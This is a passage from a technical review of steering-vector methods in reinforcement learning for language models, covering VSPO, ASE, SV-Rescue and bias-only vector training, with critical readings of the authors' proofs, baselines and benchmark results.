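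Another option would be to keep the vector on while computing the gradient. The text would then be on-policy for the steered model, but the weights would adapt to the vector, and removing it could hurt performance. Hints in the prompt have a similar problem. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* examines two models trained with half of the reference solution in the prompt. When the hint was removed, the share of training problems they solved at least once in eight attempts fell by 27.34% for the smaller model and 10.83% for the larger one. Some of that drop comes from losing half a solution, so the figures overstate how much the models had come to depend on hints.

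The effect of the missing correction depends on how far the steered text is from what the policy would write. Zhang and colleagues measured this distance by the average negative log-likelihood per token under the original model, which is lower for text the model is more likely to produce. Even at the largest strength used in training, steered answers had a lower value than answers produced by style prompts or by rewriting, especially for expert explanations. This favors steering, but an average can hide a few very improbable tokens, which are the ones w would reduce most. The measurement also covers only the training text, so it doesn't show how far the finished policy moved from the base model.

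### The bandit analysis

Zhang and colleagues give a proof that VSPO can need fewer updates than reward shaping in a bandit problem, where the policy picks one of K actions and receives a reward, with no text involved. Action i has a task reward x(i), a behavior score y(i) and a total reward r(i) = x(i) + αy(i). The target is the action with the highest behavior score, with ties broken in favor of higher task reward. The weight α is large enough that the target also has the highest total reward.

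Steering turns the policy π into two distributions, π⁺ and π⁻, and the analysis assumes their average is exactly π. Half of each group comes from π⁺ and half from π⁻. The bonus for an action is α times the average behavior score of the distribution it came from. Unlike the algorithm's bonus, this one shrinks if steering stops working.

With reward shaping, the policy's expected reward is within ε of the best possible after

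T = Δmax · log(C/ε) / [2η(1 − 1/G)Δmin]

updates. Here G is the group size, η is the step size, and C depends on the starting policy. Δmin and Δmax are the smallest and largest differences in total reward between the target and another action. For VSPO the number is

T = λΔmax · log(C/ε) / [2η√(1 − 1/G) · ((1 − 1/G)Δmin + γ)]

The factor λ is the range of x plus α times the range of y, divided by Δmax, and is at least 1. The new quantity γ measures how strongly steering favors the target. VSPO has the smaller bound whenever

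γ > min(λ, λ²/4) · Δmin

For groups of eight with λ = 2, the VSPO bound is about 35% lower if γ is twice Δmin, and more than twice as high if γ is zero. Both formulas are upper bounds derived using expected scores instead of sampled ones, so a smaller bound does not by itself prove that VSPO is faster.

The result also requires the steering to be "γ-good". Let c(i) = (π⁺(i) − π⁻(i)) / 2π(i) be the relative contrast that steering produces for action i, and let c\* and y\* be the contrast and behavior score of the target. At every step, and for every other action i, two conditions must hold:

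D(c\* − c(i)) / 2G ≥ γ

D_y(c\* − c(i)) ≥ 2(y\* − y(i))

D is the difference between π⁺ and π⁻ in average total reward, and D_y is the difference in average behavior score. Roughly, steering must favor the target over every other action by a margin at least proportional to the difference in behavior.

The second condition can't hold throughout training if the actions differ in behavior at all. Because π is the average of π⁺ and π⁻, every contrast lies between −1 and 1, so c\* − c(i) is at most 2. For the action with the lowest behavior score, D_y must then be as large as the whole range of scores. That requires one steered distribution to always pick a highest-scoring action and the other to always pick a lowest-scoring one. The policy, as their average, would then pick a lowest-scoring action half of the time at every step, so it would never converge on the target.

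With two actions, showing the behavior or not, the condition holds only when the policy shows the behavior exactly half of the time. If the policy shows it 1% of the time, π⁺ can show it at most 2% of the time, so D_y is at most 0.02, while the condition requires about 0.2. The theorem therefore doesn't cover rare behaviors, which VSPO was designed for.

The trouble comes from the averaging assumption, which real steering can violate by making a rare behavior far more than twice as common. The same assumption removes the off-policy problem from the analysis, because a group drawn half from π⁺ and half from π⁻ has the same expected composition as one drawn from π. A proof without this assumption would have to deal with the mismatch between the steered policies and π. For now, the case for VSPO depends on the experiments.

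### Expertise and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to give expert explanations and, separately, elementary ones. Each reinforcement learning run lasted 100 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the style. Each cell of the table gives the expertise score, then the accuracy in percent. For elementary explanations, a lower expertise score is better.

| Benchmark and style | Original model | SFT on teacher answers | SFT, then GRPO | Reward-shaped GRPO | GRPO with a style prompt | VSPO |
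|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, expert | 26.3 / 44.0 | 45.0 / 66.3 | 29.1 / 71.6 | 30.6 / 63.5 | 30.5 / 59.2 | 64.3 / 75.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, elementary | 26.3 / 44.0 | 21.4 / 64.9 | 28.0 / 67.5 | 25.8 / 60.1 | 26.1 / 52.9 | 12.4 / 73.7 |
| MATH, expert | 26.5 / 75.1 | 43.1 / 74.0 | 38.1 / 75.2 | 27.0 / 75.2 | 39.8 / 75.3 | 46.1 / 83.6 |
| MATH, elementary | 26.5 / 75.1 | 22.4 / 73.9 | 24.8 / 77.0 | 24.3 / 73.7 | 20.1 / 76.4 | 19.9 / 84.5 |

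VSPO did best in every row of the table, and it also beat two self-distillation methods not shown there in every comparison. Its lead in style is large on MMLU-Pro but small on MATH, where it scored 3 points higher than fine-tuning on teacher answers for expert explanations and 0.2 points higher than the style prompt for elementary ones. Its advantage on MATH is mostly in accuracy.

That advantage in accuracy is hard to explain by exploration of style. Reward-shaped GRPO, which used an AI judge's feedback as the behavior reward, scored 75.2% and 73.7% on MATH after training, about the same as the untrained model. So it learned almost nothing about the task in 100 steps, even though its reward included correctness. Perhaps the judge's scores outweighed the task reward, or the settings suited VSPO better. A GRPO run rewarded only for correctness would have helped distinguish these explanations,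 but the table doesn't include one.

The other baselines were also at a disadvantage. Supervised fine-tuning used only as many teacher answers as the vector construction did. When GRPO followed fine-tuning, the expertise score on MMLU-Pro fell from 45.0 back to 29.1 while accuracy rose, which would be expected if GRPO rewarded only correctness.

The style-prompt baseline is the most similar to VSPO. It adds a style instruction during sampling and removes it for the update, so it has the same off-policy mismatch. But as described, it gives every rollout the same instruction and has no bonus for style, so it doesn't favor more expert answers over less expert ones within a group. A closer comparison would vary the strength of the instruction across rollouts and add VSPO's bonus. The prompts may also have been faulty, because the elementary template printed in the appendix opens with a request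 for a solution "at an expert review level".

The model that scored the styles had also written the contrasting pairs, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the scoring with Qwen3-4B for VSPO and for fine-tuning on teacher answers. VSPO still scored higher in all four settings, for example 73.6 against 52.9 for expert explanations on MMLU-Pro. Qwen3-4B isn't fully independent either, because it is the original version of the model they had trained. The absolute scores also leave room for improvement. The paper's sample of an expert answer starts by defining four basic terms of behavioral psychology, although the style was meant to skip basic concepts.

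### Confidence, misleading prompts and length

For confident and cautious styles on MMLU-Pro, Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern, in a chart without exact figures.

The test with misleading prompts is more informative about exploration. Each prompt contains a wrong answer and pressure to agree with it, and the original model is correct only 23.6% of the time. The baseline needs no separate behavior score here, because an answer that resists the pressure is more likely to be correct. VSPO reached 64.2%, the highest accuracy of the methods compared. It also began training with a higher average reward, which is consistent with steering having supplied correct answers that the policy rarely sampled by itself.

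If the model had a 23.6% chance of answering correctly on every prompt, about 26% of groups of five in ordinary GRPO would contain no correct answer, and most groups would still provide a signal. The actual share of groups with no correct answer must be higher, because chances differ between prompts and the hardest ones produce mostly failures. Still, this behavior was less rare than the motivation for VSPO suggests.

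To test brevity, they trained two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using verbosity vectors from earlier work, and compared VSPO with a length penalty. On MMLU-Pro, VSPO's answers were about 10% shorter than the penalty's (2,345 tokens against 2,617) and slightly more accurate (60.8% against 59.1%), although the vectors came from mathematical questions. This advantage is much smaller than in the expertise tests. Length varies in any group of rollouts and a program can measure it exactly, so reward shaping can favor the shorter answers.

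Zhang and colleagues report no seeds or error bars for any of these results. The 34-point gap in expertise between VSPO and reward shaping on MMLU-Pro is unlikely to be due to chance, but a 1.7-point gain in accuracy could be.

### Steering for exploration alone

Several other 2026 methods change how rollouts are sampled to make them more varied. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) adds random noise to the hidden states of half the rollouts in each group while a vision-language model processes the prompt. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) promotes certain tokens at sentence boundaries where the model is uncertain how to continue, without changing activations. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* is closest to VSPO and includes the most useful controls. Its method, ASE, steers only to find correct answers, so the reward is correctness, with no bonus that depends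 on the vector.

ASE needs no teacher. Whenever a group contains both correct and wrong answers, it pairs them and subtracts the average activation of the wrong answer from that of the correct one. It sorts the accumulated differences into three clusters and uses the average of each cluster as a steering direction. For each later prompt, it samples eight rollouts, two unsteered and two steered along each direction. It recomputes the directions as the policy changes. Groups with no correct answer contribute nothing to the directions, so ASE relies on directions learned from problems the policy sometimes solves to help with problems it never solves.

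The researchers froze a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model and sampled eight answers to each of 954 problems. At least one answer was correct on 54.09% of the problems without steering and on 56.50% with it, a difference of 23 problems. After training, with steering switched off, average accuracy on six visual mathematics benchmarks was 55.67%, compared with 50.26% for GRPO. On six text mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 30.34%, compared with 25.47% for GRPO, and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 50.83%, compared with 48.96%. Steering the smaller text model before training raised its average only from 18.74% to 18.86%, so nearly all of the gain came through training.

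The controls on Qwen3-1.7B-Base replaced the directions with others and left the rest of the method unchanged:

| Directions | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 25.47% |
| Random | 27.76% |
| Correct and wrong labels shuffled | 27.56% |
| Reversed | 27.87% |
| From wrong toward correct (ASE) | 30.34% |

Steering with random directions kept about half of the improvement, and so did steering with directions that point from correct answers toward wrong ones. Variety among the rollouts seems to help whatever its source, and the learned directions add about 2.5 more points. Dr. GRPO, a variant that changes how advantages are normalized and doesn't use steering, scored 27.73%, the same as random steering. These results also appear to come from single runs.

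In the supervised fine-tuning experiments of Chen and colleagues, random vectors lowered accuracy by more than 4 points. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a fixed answer, so a random vector only interferes with learning. In reinforcement learning, the vector changes which answers the model produces, and the checker then rejects the bad ones. VSPO has this protection for correctness but not for the secondary behavior, because its bonus is fixed before the policy starts generating an answer.

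## Ranking wrong answers by a correctness direction

Steering the rollouts makes a correct answer more likely, but on the hardest problems the policy may still find none, and then GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. Chen and colleagues address this case in the reinforcement learning half of their paper with SV-Rescue, which ranks the wrong answers using a direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones. The ranking produces an update even when every answer in the group is wrong, and the method does not modify the activations.

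### Groups with no correct answer

Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, counted the groups with no correct answer while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with 16 rollouts per problem. These made up nearly 45% of groups early in training and about 35% at the end. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance across training checkpoints. This doesn't show that losing these groups hurts performance, since a weaker model fails more problems anyway.

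The trainer can try to avoid such groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples answers for more prompts than it needs and drops the prompts whose answers all get the same reward. As *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the trainer still spends the full compute on generating the dropped answers. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) keeps a running estimate of how often the policy solves each prompt and uses it to choose prompts likely to give mixed rewards. Both approaches concentrate training on problems the model already solves sometimes. More rollouts per problem help with those it solves rarely. At a success rate of 5%, going from 8 rollouts to 32 cuts the share of all-wrong groups from 66% to 19%, but takes four times the compute.

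A stronger model can also supply the correct answers that a group of rollouts lacks. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds a supervised loss on a teacher's correct answers, but only for prompts where every rollout failed. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the teacher's answer in the prompt. The student sees a correct answer from the teacher and a wrong one of its own, without being told which is which, and writes new answers that the trainer scores as usual. A second prompt lists the student's wrong answers. With a 27-billion-parameter teacher, a 0.8-billion-parameter student trained with both prompts averaged 50.3% on 16 vision-language benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for GRPO that also revisited hard problems.

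Without a teacher, the trainer has to find some difference among the wrong answers. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, use entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, to assign advantages when all rewards in a group are equal. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that high entropy doesn't distinguish a useful step from a confused one, so the method may reinforce errors. LENS, by Feng and colleagues, penalizes a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was in it. It raised accuracy on MATH from 54.1% to 56.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.1% to 68.6% for Qwen-2.5-3B, averaged over two runs. SV-Rescue also works without a teacher, but ranks wrong answers by their activations.

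### How SV-Rescue computes the advantage

Before training, the model answers some of the training prompts, and the checker labels each answer correct or wrong. The vector v is the mean activation for correct answers minus the mean for wrong answers, at a middle layer. Chen and colleagues compute v from 500 samples and keep it fixed. During training, each rollout's score z is the average projection of its activations onto v, after scaling v to length 1, over the second half of the answer. For example, in two dimensions, with v = (3, −1), an activation of (2, 2) has a projection of (2 × 3 − 2 × 1) / √10, or about 1.26.

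The trainer standardizes the scores within each group, as GRPO does with rewards, to get z̄. It then changes the advantage of the wrong rollouts only:

A = (GRPO advantage) + λz̄, with λ = 0.1

Correct rollouts keep their ordinary advantage. (Advantage Modification, a method against reward hacking, also adjusts advantages by a direction, but does so to penalize hacks.)

Here is an invented group of four wrong answers:

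| Rollout | Score z | Standardized score z̄ | GRPO advantage | SV-Rescue advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.60 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.53 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −1.07 | 0 | −0.11 |

GRPO learns nothing from this group. SV-Rescue makes rollout 1 more likely and rollouts 3 and 4 less likely, with advantages about a tenth the size of those in a group with mixed rewards.

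Standardizing removes the scale of the scores, so 0.503, 0.500, 0.499 and 0.498 would produce the same advantages as scores with proportionally larger gaps. A group whose answers are practically tied therefore gets as strong an update as a group with clear differences. LENS avoids this in all-wrong groups by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

In groups with mixed rewards, SV-Rescue ranks the wrong answers but can't give any of them a positive advantage when there are eight rollouts per prompt, the number Chen and colleagues use. If only one rollout is correct, each wrong answer has a GRPO advantage of −0.38. A standardized score in a group of eight can't exceed √7, about 2.65, so SV-Rescue adds at most 0.26, and the advantage stays negative. With 16 rollouts and the same λ, a wrong answer could get a positive advantage even though the group contained a correct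 one.

### Reinforcing an answer that is wrong

In an all-wrong group, some wrong answers get a positive advantage unless all the scores are equal. This could help when a wrong answer follows a sound method but contains one arithmetic error. If it scores higher than a muddled answer, the update strengthens a method that could succeed next time.

*TRUER* (2026) describes how reinforcing wrong answers can backfire when there is no checker and the most common answer earns the reward. In its example, 18 of 32 rollouts share a wrong answer and 10 give the correct one. GRPO assigns an advantage of 0.88 to the shared answer and −1.13 to all others, including the correct one, and repeated updates can make the correct answer hard to recover. SV-Rescue's advantages are much smaller, and it never lowers the advantage of a correct answer that the policy has sampled. But it can still take probability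 away from correct answers that the policy hasn't sampled yet.

A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose the policy picks from a fixed list of answers, and each answer has its own adjustable log-odds weight. The advantages in an all-wrong group sum to zero, so a small update doesn't change the weight of an unsampled correct answer. Its probability changes only because the other weights do, in proportion to

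−(A₁π₁ + A₂π₂ + … )

where Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i and πᵢ the probability of its answer. If the update favors wrong answers that were already likely, the correct answer loses probability. If it favors unlikely ones, the correct answer gains.

LENS favors wrong answers that the language model was less confident in, so it helps in this simplified model. The effect of SV-Rescue depends on whether high-scoring answers are also the likely ones. They may well be, because models tend to be more confident when they are correct, and a direction computed from correct and wrong answers could pick up that confidence. SV-Rescue and LENS would then push the same group in opposite directions. However, a real policy uses the same weights for all its answers, so strengthening a good method in a wrong answer can also make correct answers more likely. For SV-Rescue to help in all-wrong groups, this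 effect has to outweigh the direct loss.

### Results on mathematics and code

Chen and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K, on DeepScaleR (harder mathematics problems) and on DeepCoder (programming problems). The table shows accuracy on each dataset's test problems. SV-Explore combines SV-Rescue with a change to the sampling temperature.

| Model | Training data | GRPO | SV-Rescue | SV-Explore |
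|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 77.72 | 78.35 | 79.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 40.22 | 41.76 | 42.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | DeepCoder | 13.98 | 16.13 | 12.90 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 90.76 | 91.04 | 91.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | DeepScaleR | 52.33 | 54.12 | 55.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | DeepCoder | 37.19 | 35.18 | 36.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 81.83 | 84.49 | 86.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DeepScaleR | 36.69 | 38.89 | 38.92 |
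| Llama-3.2-3B | DeepCoder | 21.05 | 21.05 | 24.21 |

On mathematics, SV-Rescue beat GRPO in all six comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. Llama gained the most. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Llama starting as the weakest model, which gave SV-Rescue the most wrong answers to rank. But Qwen2.5-1.5B finished GRPO training on GSM8K with lower accuracy than Llama, so it must also have had plenty of wrong answers, yet it gained only 0.63 points. Llama's training also updated all the weights, while the Qwen models trained only LoRA adapters, and this may have affected the size of the gain.

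On code, SV-Rescue helped one model, hurt another and left the third unchanged. The tests may be too small to show a difference. Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores match 13, 15 and 12 correct answers out of 93, and Llama's increase to 24.21% matches three more correct answers out of 95. This explanation is simpler than Chen and colleagues' suggestion that code needs a different correctness direction from mathematics, as in their supervised experiments. The vector that failed in those experiments pointed toward the style of the reference answers, whereas SV-Rescue's vector already contrasts correct answers with wrong ones. The direction could also be poor, since a model that solves about one programming problem in seven provides few correct answers to average.

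They also tested the GSM8K models on MATH-500, the DeepScaleR models on two years of the AIME competition, and the DeepCoder models on LiveCodeBench. Each cell gives the accuracy of GRPO, SV-Rescue and SV-Explore, in that order.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.6 / 35.8 / 37.0 | 1.67 / 3.33 / 2.33 | 0.33 / 1.00 / 0.67 | 7.75 / 7.75 / 8.25 |
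| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 / 56.8 / 56.4 | 22.00 / 23.33 / 24.66 | 21.00 / 22.66 / 22.00 | 34.0 / 33.0 / 36.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.6 / 32.0 / 30.8 | 4.00 / 4.33 / 4.33 | 0.33 / 0.67 / 1.00 | 20.5 / 22.5 / 21.25 |

The clearest gain is on MATH-500, where Llama solved 27 more of the 500 problems with SV-Rescue than with GRPO. The AIME results are weak evidence about the two smaller models. Each year's exam has 30 problems, and the models answered each problem ten times, so Llama's rise from 4.00% to 4.33% is one more correct answer out of 300.

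### Separating SV-Rescue from the temperature

SV-Explore has the highest accuracy in all six mathematics rows of the main table, but this doesn't isolate the vector's effect, because SV-Explore also changes the sampling temperature. The runs start at 0.7, and SV-Explore raises the temperature after steps that produced many all-wrong groups. A higher temperature makes sampling more random, which can find correct answers without ranking wrong ones, much as random steering directions provided about half of ASE's improvement.

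Chen and colleagues ran the temperature schedule on its own for the two Qwen models on GSM8K:

| Model | GRPO | SV-Rescue alone | Temperature schedule alone | Both (SV-Explore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.72 | 78.35 | 78.72 | 79.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.76 | 91.04 | 91.79 | 91.99 |

The schedule alone produced 1.00 of the 1.46 points Qwen2.5-1.5B gained and 1.03 of the 1.23 points Qwen3-4B gained. Adding SV-Rescue produced the other 0.46 and 0.20 points, or about six and three of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. There was no schedule-only run on Llama, so it's unclear how much of Llama's rise from 81.83% to 86.71%, the largest in the table, came from the vector.

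### Random directions and repeated runs

Another control replaces v with a random vector of the same length. On GSM8K, this gave 77.54% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 90.35% for Qwen3-4B. Both scores are slightly below GRPO's, and they are 0.81 and 0.69 points below SV-Rescue's. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on the direction of v. They may be right, but the differences are no larger than those between runs of the same method.

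They repeated the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs on GSM8K with three seeds, and included the entropy method of Le and colleagues:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.60 | 0.51 |
| SV-Rescue | 78.13 | 0.93 |
| Entropy-based advantages | 78.64 | 0.80 |
| Both | 78.87 | 0.59 |

SV-Rescue's gain of 0.53 points is smaller than its standard error of about 0.6, so it could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a gain of that size would take around 30 runs per method. The entropy method alone did better than SV-Rescue alone, and combining them raised the mean by another 0.23 points, which could also be chance. Chen and colleagues accept that SV-Rescue is weaker alone and recommend adding it to other methods.

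The main table is more encouraging because SV-Rescue beats GRPO in all six mathematics comparisons, which would happen only about once in 64 times if it had no effect. This favors a small benefit on mathematics, but the three-seed test shows that we can conclude little about its size from any one row. The benchmarks outside the training data add less support than the same number of independent tests would, because they test the same trained models again.

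### What the frozen direction measures

Chen and colleagues freeze v because recomputing it would create a moving target and add computation at every step. But v may stop tracking correctness as the policy changes. Training itself could cause this by rewarding wrong answers for resembling the original model's correct answers. The checker's reward outweighs this effect on problems the policy sometimes solves, but only the KL penalty opposes the ranking on problems it never solves. Standardizing keeps the ranking's effect equally strong there, however small the real differences between answers become.

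The direction may also include more than correctness from the start. Correct answers come more often from easy problems, and Chen and colleagues do not pair correct and wrong answers to the same prompt when they compute v. The difference in means can therefore include other traits of answers to easy problems, such as being short. A short wrong answer to a hard problem could then outrank a longer one with better reasoning. ASE removes this difference between prompts by pairing answers within a group.

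To check their choice of layer, Chen and colleagues measured the correlation between the score and correctness on 2,000 held-out GSM8K rollouts, before and after training. The correlation was highest about two-thirds of the way through the network, and the middle layer they used reached 80–90% of that peak. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 78.66% on GSM8K using the best layer and 78.35% using the middle layer, a difference well within the noise. The 80–90% figure compares layers, so it doesn't measure how much the direction deteriorated during training.

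A correlation over all rollouts also tests an easier task than the one SV-Rescue performs. The correlation can be high because the score separates correct answers from wrong ones, or easy problems from hard ones, even if it doesn't separate near misses from nonsense. Checking whether it does would require grading the steps of wrong answers to the same problem and comparing the grades with the scores, and Chen and colleagues report no such test. Feng and colleagues note that grading intermediate steps is labor-intensive and that accurate ways to automate it remain underexplored, which is one reason to want a substitute like v that takes less labor.

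Some indirect evidence suggests that a frozen direction can remain useful. Han and colleagues' vectors changed little during ordinary reinforcement learning, though that training did not push along them. In Chen and colleagues' supervised experiments, recomputing the vector every 200 steps gave 60.2% on GSM8K, no better than the 61.1% with a fixed vector.

The random-direction control also gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy would drop if v became completely uninformative. Random rankings lowered accuracy by only 0.18 and 0.41 points relative to GRPO, so an uninformative direction seems to do little harm in a short run at λ = 0.1. A direction that consistently favored bad reasoning could do more harm, because its errors would add up over many updates instead of partly canceling.

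## Training only the vectors with reinforcement learning

SV-Rescue fixes a vector before training and lets reinforcement learning change the weights. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) instead froze every weight and used reinforcement learning to train one added vector per layer. In six of the seven models they tried, this raised accuracy in mathematics about as much as training the whole model did.

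These vectors stay in the model when it is used, unlike those in preventative steering and VSPO. They hold everything the model learned from its rewards, and switching them off restores the original model exactly. This makes them convenient for studying what reinforcement learning changes. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines these changes layer by layer.

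### One vector per layer

The model adds a vector s to the activation h at the end of each layer, at every token position. Each layer has its own vector, which starts at zero. The vectors are active during sampling and updates and in the finished model, so the rollouts are on-policy and VSPO's mismatch doesn't arise.

A rollout earns a reward of 1 if its marked final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The objective is RLOO, a relative of GRPO, and the advantage in these experiments is simply

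A = r − mean

Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, rare successes count for less.

Adding the same vector at every token position limits what it can learn. The gradient for s is the sum of the gradients for that layer's activations over all token positions. Suppose a correct answer would become more likely if the activations moved up along some direction at the start of each line of algebra and down at the end. The two gradients cancel, and the vector doesn't move along that direction. It can only learn shifts that help on balance over whole answers, although later layers may respond to the same shift differently at different tokens.

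Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors contain 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. Sinii and colleagues also describe a LoRA adapter whose contribution can differ between tokens. The adapter modifies the output matrix of each layer's MLP, which processes each token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B that matrix has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so a rank-4 adapter adds 4 × (14,336 + 4,096) = 73,728 numbers per layer.

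| What training adjusts in Llama-3.1-8B | Trainable numbers | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per layer | 131,072 | 0.0016% |
| Rank-4 LoRA adapter in each layer | 2,359,296 | 0.029% |
| All weights | about 8 billion | 100% |

Vectors have few parameters, so training only them takes less memory and less copying. After each update, the trainer sends the new parameters to the program that samples rollouts. For Qwen2.5-14B, these transfers took 52 minutes per pass through the training data with full training and 34 seconds with vectors. *Think small*, a poster by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues on the same work, gives 28 minutes with full training and 22 seconds with vectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most of the other computation remains, because the model still has to generate every rollout and training still has to backpropagate through all the layers to reach the first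 vector.

### Accuracy compared with full training

Sinii and colleagues trained on the DeepScaleR problems and tested on six mathematics benchmarks: MATH-500, MinervaMath, OlympiadBench, one year of the AMC competition and two years of AIME. Each cell gives the accuracy of the untrained model, the model with trained vectors and the fully trained model, in that order.

| Model | Average of six benchmarks | MATH-500 |
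|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 / 23.2 / 22.7 | 0.9 / 57.5 / 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 / 36.4 / 37.1 | 45.9 / 74.7 / 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 / 42.3 / 41.3 | 61.7 / 80.0 / 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 / 33.9 / 33.6 | 32.2 / 70.8 / 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 / 43.3 / 43.5 | 52.2 / 79.9 / 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 / 26.1 / 26.1 | 52.3 / 58.7 / 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 / 9.1 / 11.5 | 11.2 / 25.7 / 29.8 |

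Average scores for vector-only and full training differ by at most one point in every model except Llama-3.1-8B. In that model, the vectors provided 68% of the gain from full training, and the largest shortfall was on MinervaMath, where they scored 12.4% against 18.4% for full training. Qwen2.5-1.5B started even lower and shows no shortfall, so a weak starting point alone doesn't explain the gap. Sinii and colleagues suspect that adding the same vector at every token may be part of the reason. If so, their LoRA adapter should close some of the gap, but the main comparison doesn't include it.

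Each score is an average over three evaluation seeds. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling answers but doesn't show how much the results would change if the models were retrained.

The result also depends on how good the full training was. On OlympiadBench, the vectors beat full training in five of the seven models, by up to 3.3 points. Full training can adjust far more parameters, so it had probably not reached its limit in those runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, Sinii and colleagues also quote scores for Open-Reasoner, another group's full training run, which reached 82.2% on MATH-500 and 47.9% on OlympiadBench. Their own full training reached 77.3% and 37.2%, and their vectors 74.7% and 36.6%. However, Open-Reasoner did worse on MinervaMath, and test conditions may differ between the groups.

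The decoding method also affects the results. The trained models in the table sampled their answers at temperature 1. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and full training scored 46.0% while vector training scored 42.6%. Most of that difference comes from about six of the 100 AMC and AIME problems, so it is only weak evidence that full training learned something more.

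### One layer at a time

When every layer has a vector, it is hard to tell what each one does. The follow-up therefore trained a vector in only one layer, and repeated this for every layer of two models. The trained models in this table again sampled at temperature 1.

| Average accuracy on the six benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, sampling at temperature 1 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
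| Untrained, greedy decoding | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Vector in the last layer only | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector in the second-to-last layer only | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector in the best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors in all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full training | 43.8 | 26.4 |

In both models, the best single vector provided nearly 90% of full training's gain over the starting model, which is shown in the first row. In Llama, that vector has only 4,096 entries. These results slightly overstate how well single vectors do, because the best layer was chosen by its test score.

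The first two rows show that part of the gain requires no training. Switching the untrained Llama to greedy decoding adds 9.8 points, two-thirds of what full training adds. For Qwen, the switch adds 10.5 points, compared with 29.5 from full training. At temperature 1, the model sometimes picks an unlikely token, and one such token can ruin a long calculation. Reinforcement learning makes these picks rarer by concentrating probability on tokens that were already likely.

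This isn't the whole effect, because every single-layer vector in Qwen also beat the untrained model when both used greedy decoding. With greedy decoding, a few single-layer vectors even did as well as vectors in all layers. The researchers conclude that a single vector can find the right mechanism but can't reduce the randomness of sampling enough.

### The last layer and the opening word

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A vector added at this point passes through no later layers, so apart from the effect of a final normalization step, it adds a fixed amount to each token's score. The amount is largest for tokens whose rows in the matrix point the same way as the vector.

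For Qwen, the best-aligned token was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. The researchers then compared next-token probabilities with and without the vector on 1,000 problems. The largest increases were again for "To" and were concentrated at the first token of the answer.

The vector is the same at every position, but a fixed boost matters only where the token was already plausible. Adding 2 to a token's score raises its probability to 65% if it started at 20%, but only to 0.07% if it started at 0.01%. Boosting "To" therefore matters at the start of a solution, where it is a plausible first word, but not in the middle of an equation.

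To test whether the opening word causes the improvement, the researchers appended "To" to each prompt and ran the untrained model without any vector. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of what the last-layer vector had added. Full training adds about twice as much, 21.2 points under greedy decoding. Perhaps starting with "To" leads the model into a worked solution, such as "To find the area, we first..."

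The effect in Llama is weaker. The last-layer vector aligns with no token by more than 0.12, and it mainly promotes "Step" at the start of the answer. Appending "Step" to the prompt also helped, and worked better than the vector under greedy decoding. The researchers attribute this to the vector staying active after the first token, which disturbs the rest of the answer. Both words appeared again when they trained the vectors on a different set of problems.

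### The second-to-last layer

A vector in the second-to-last layer passes through one more layer before the unembedding. In that layer, attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP then processes each position separately. To find out which of the two matters, the researchers added the trained vector at different points and measured accuracy.

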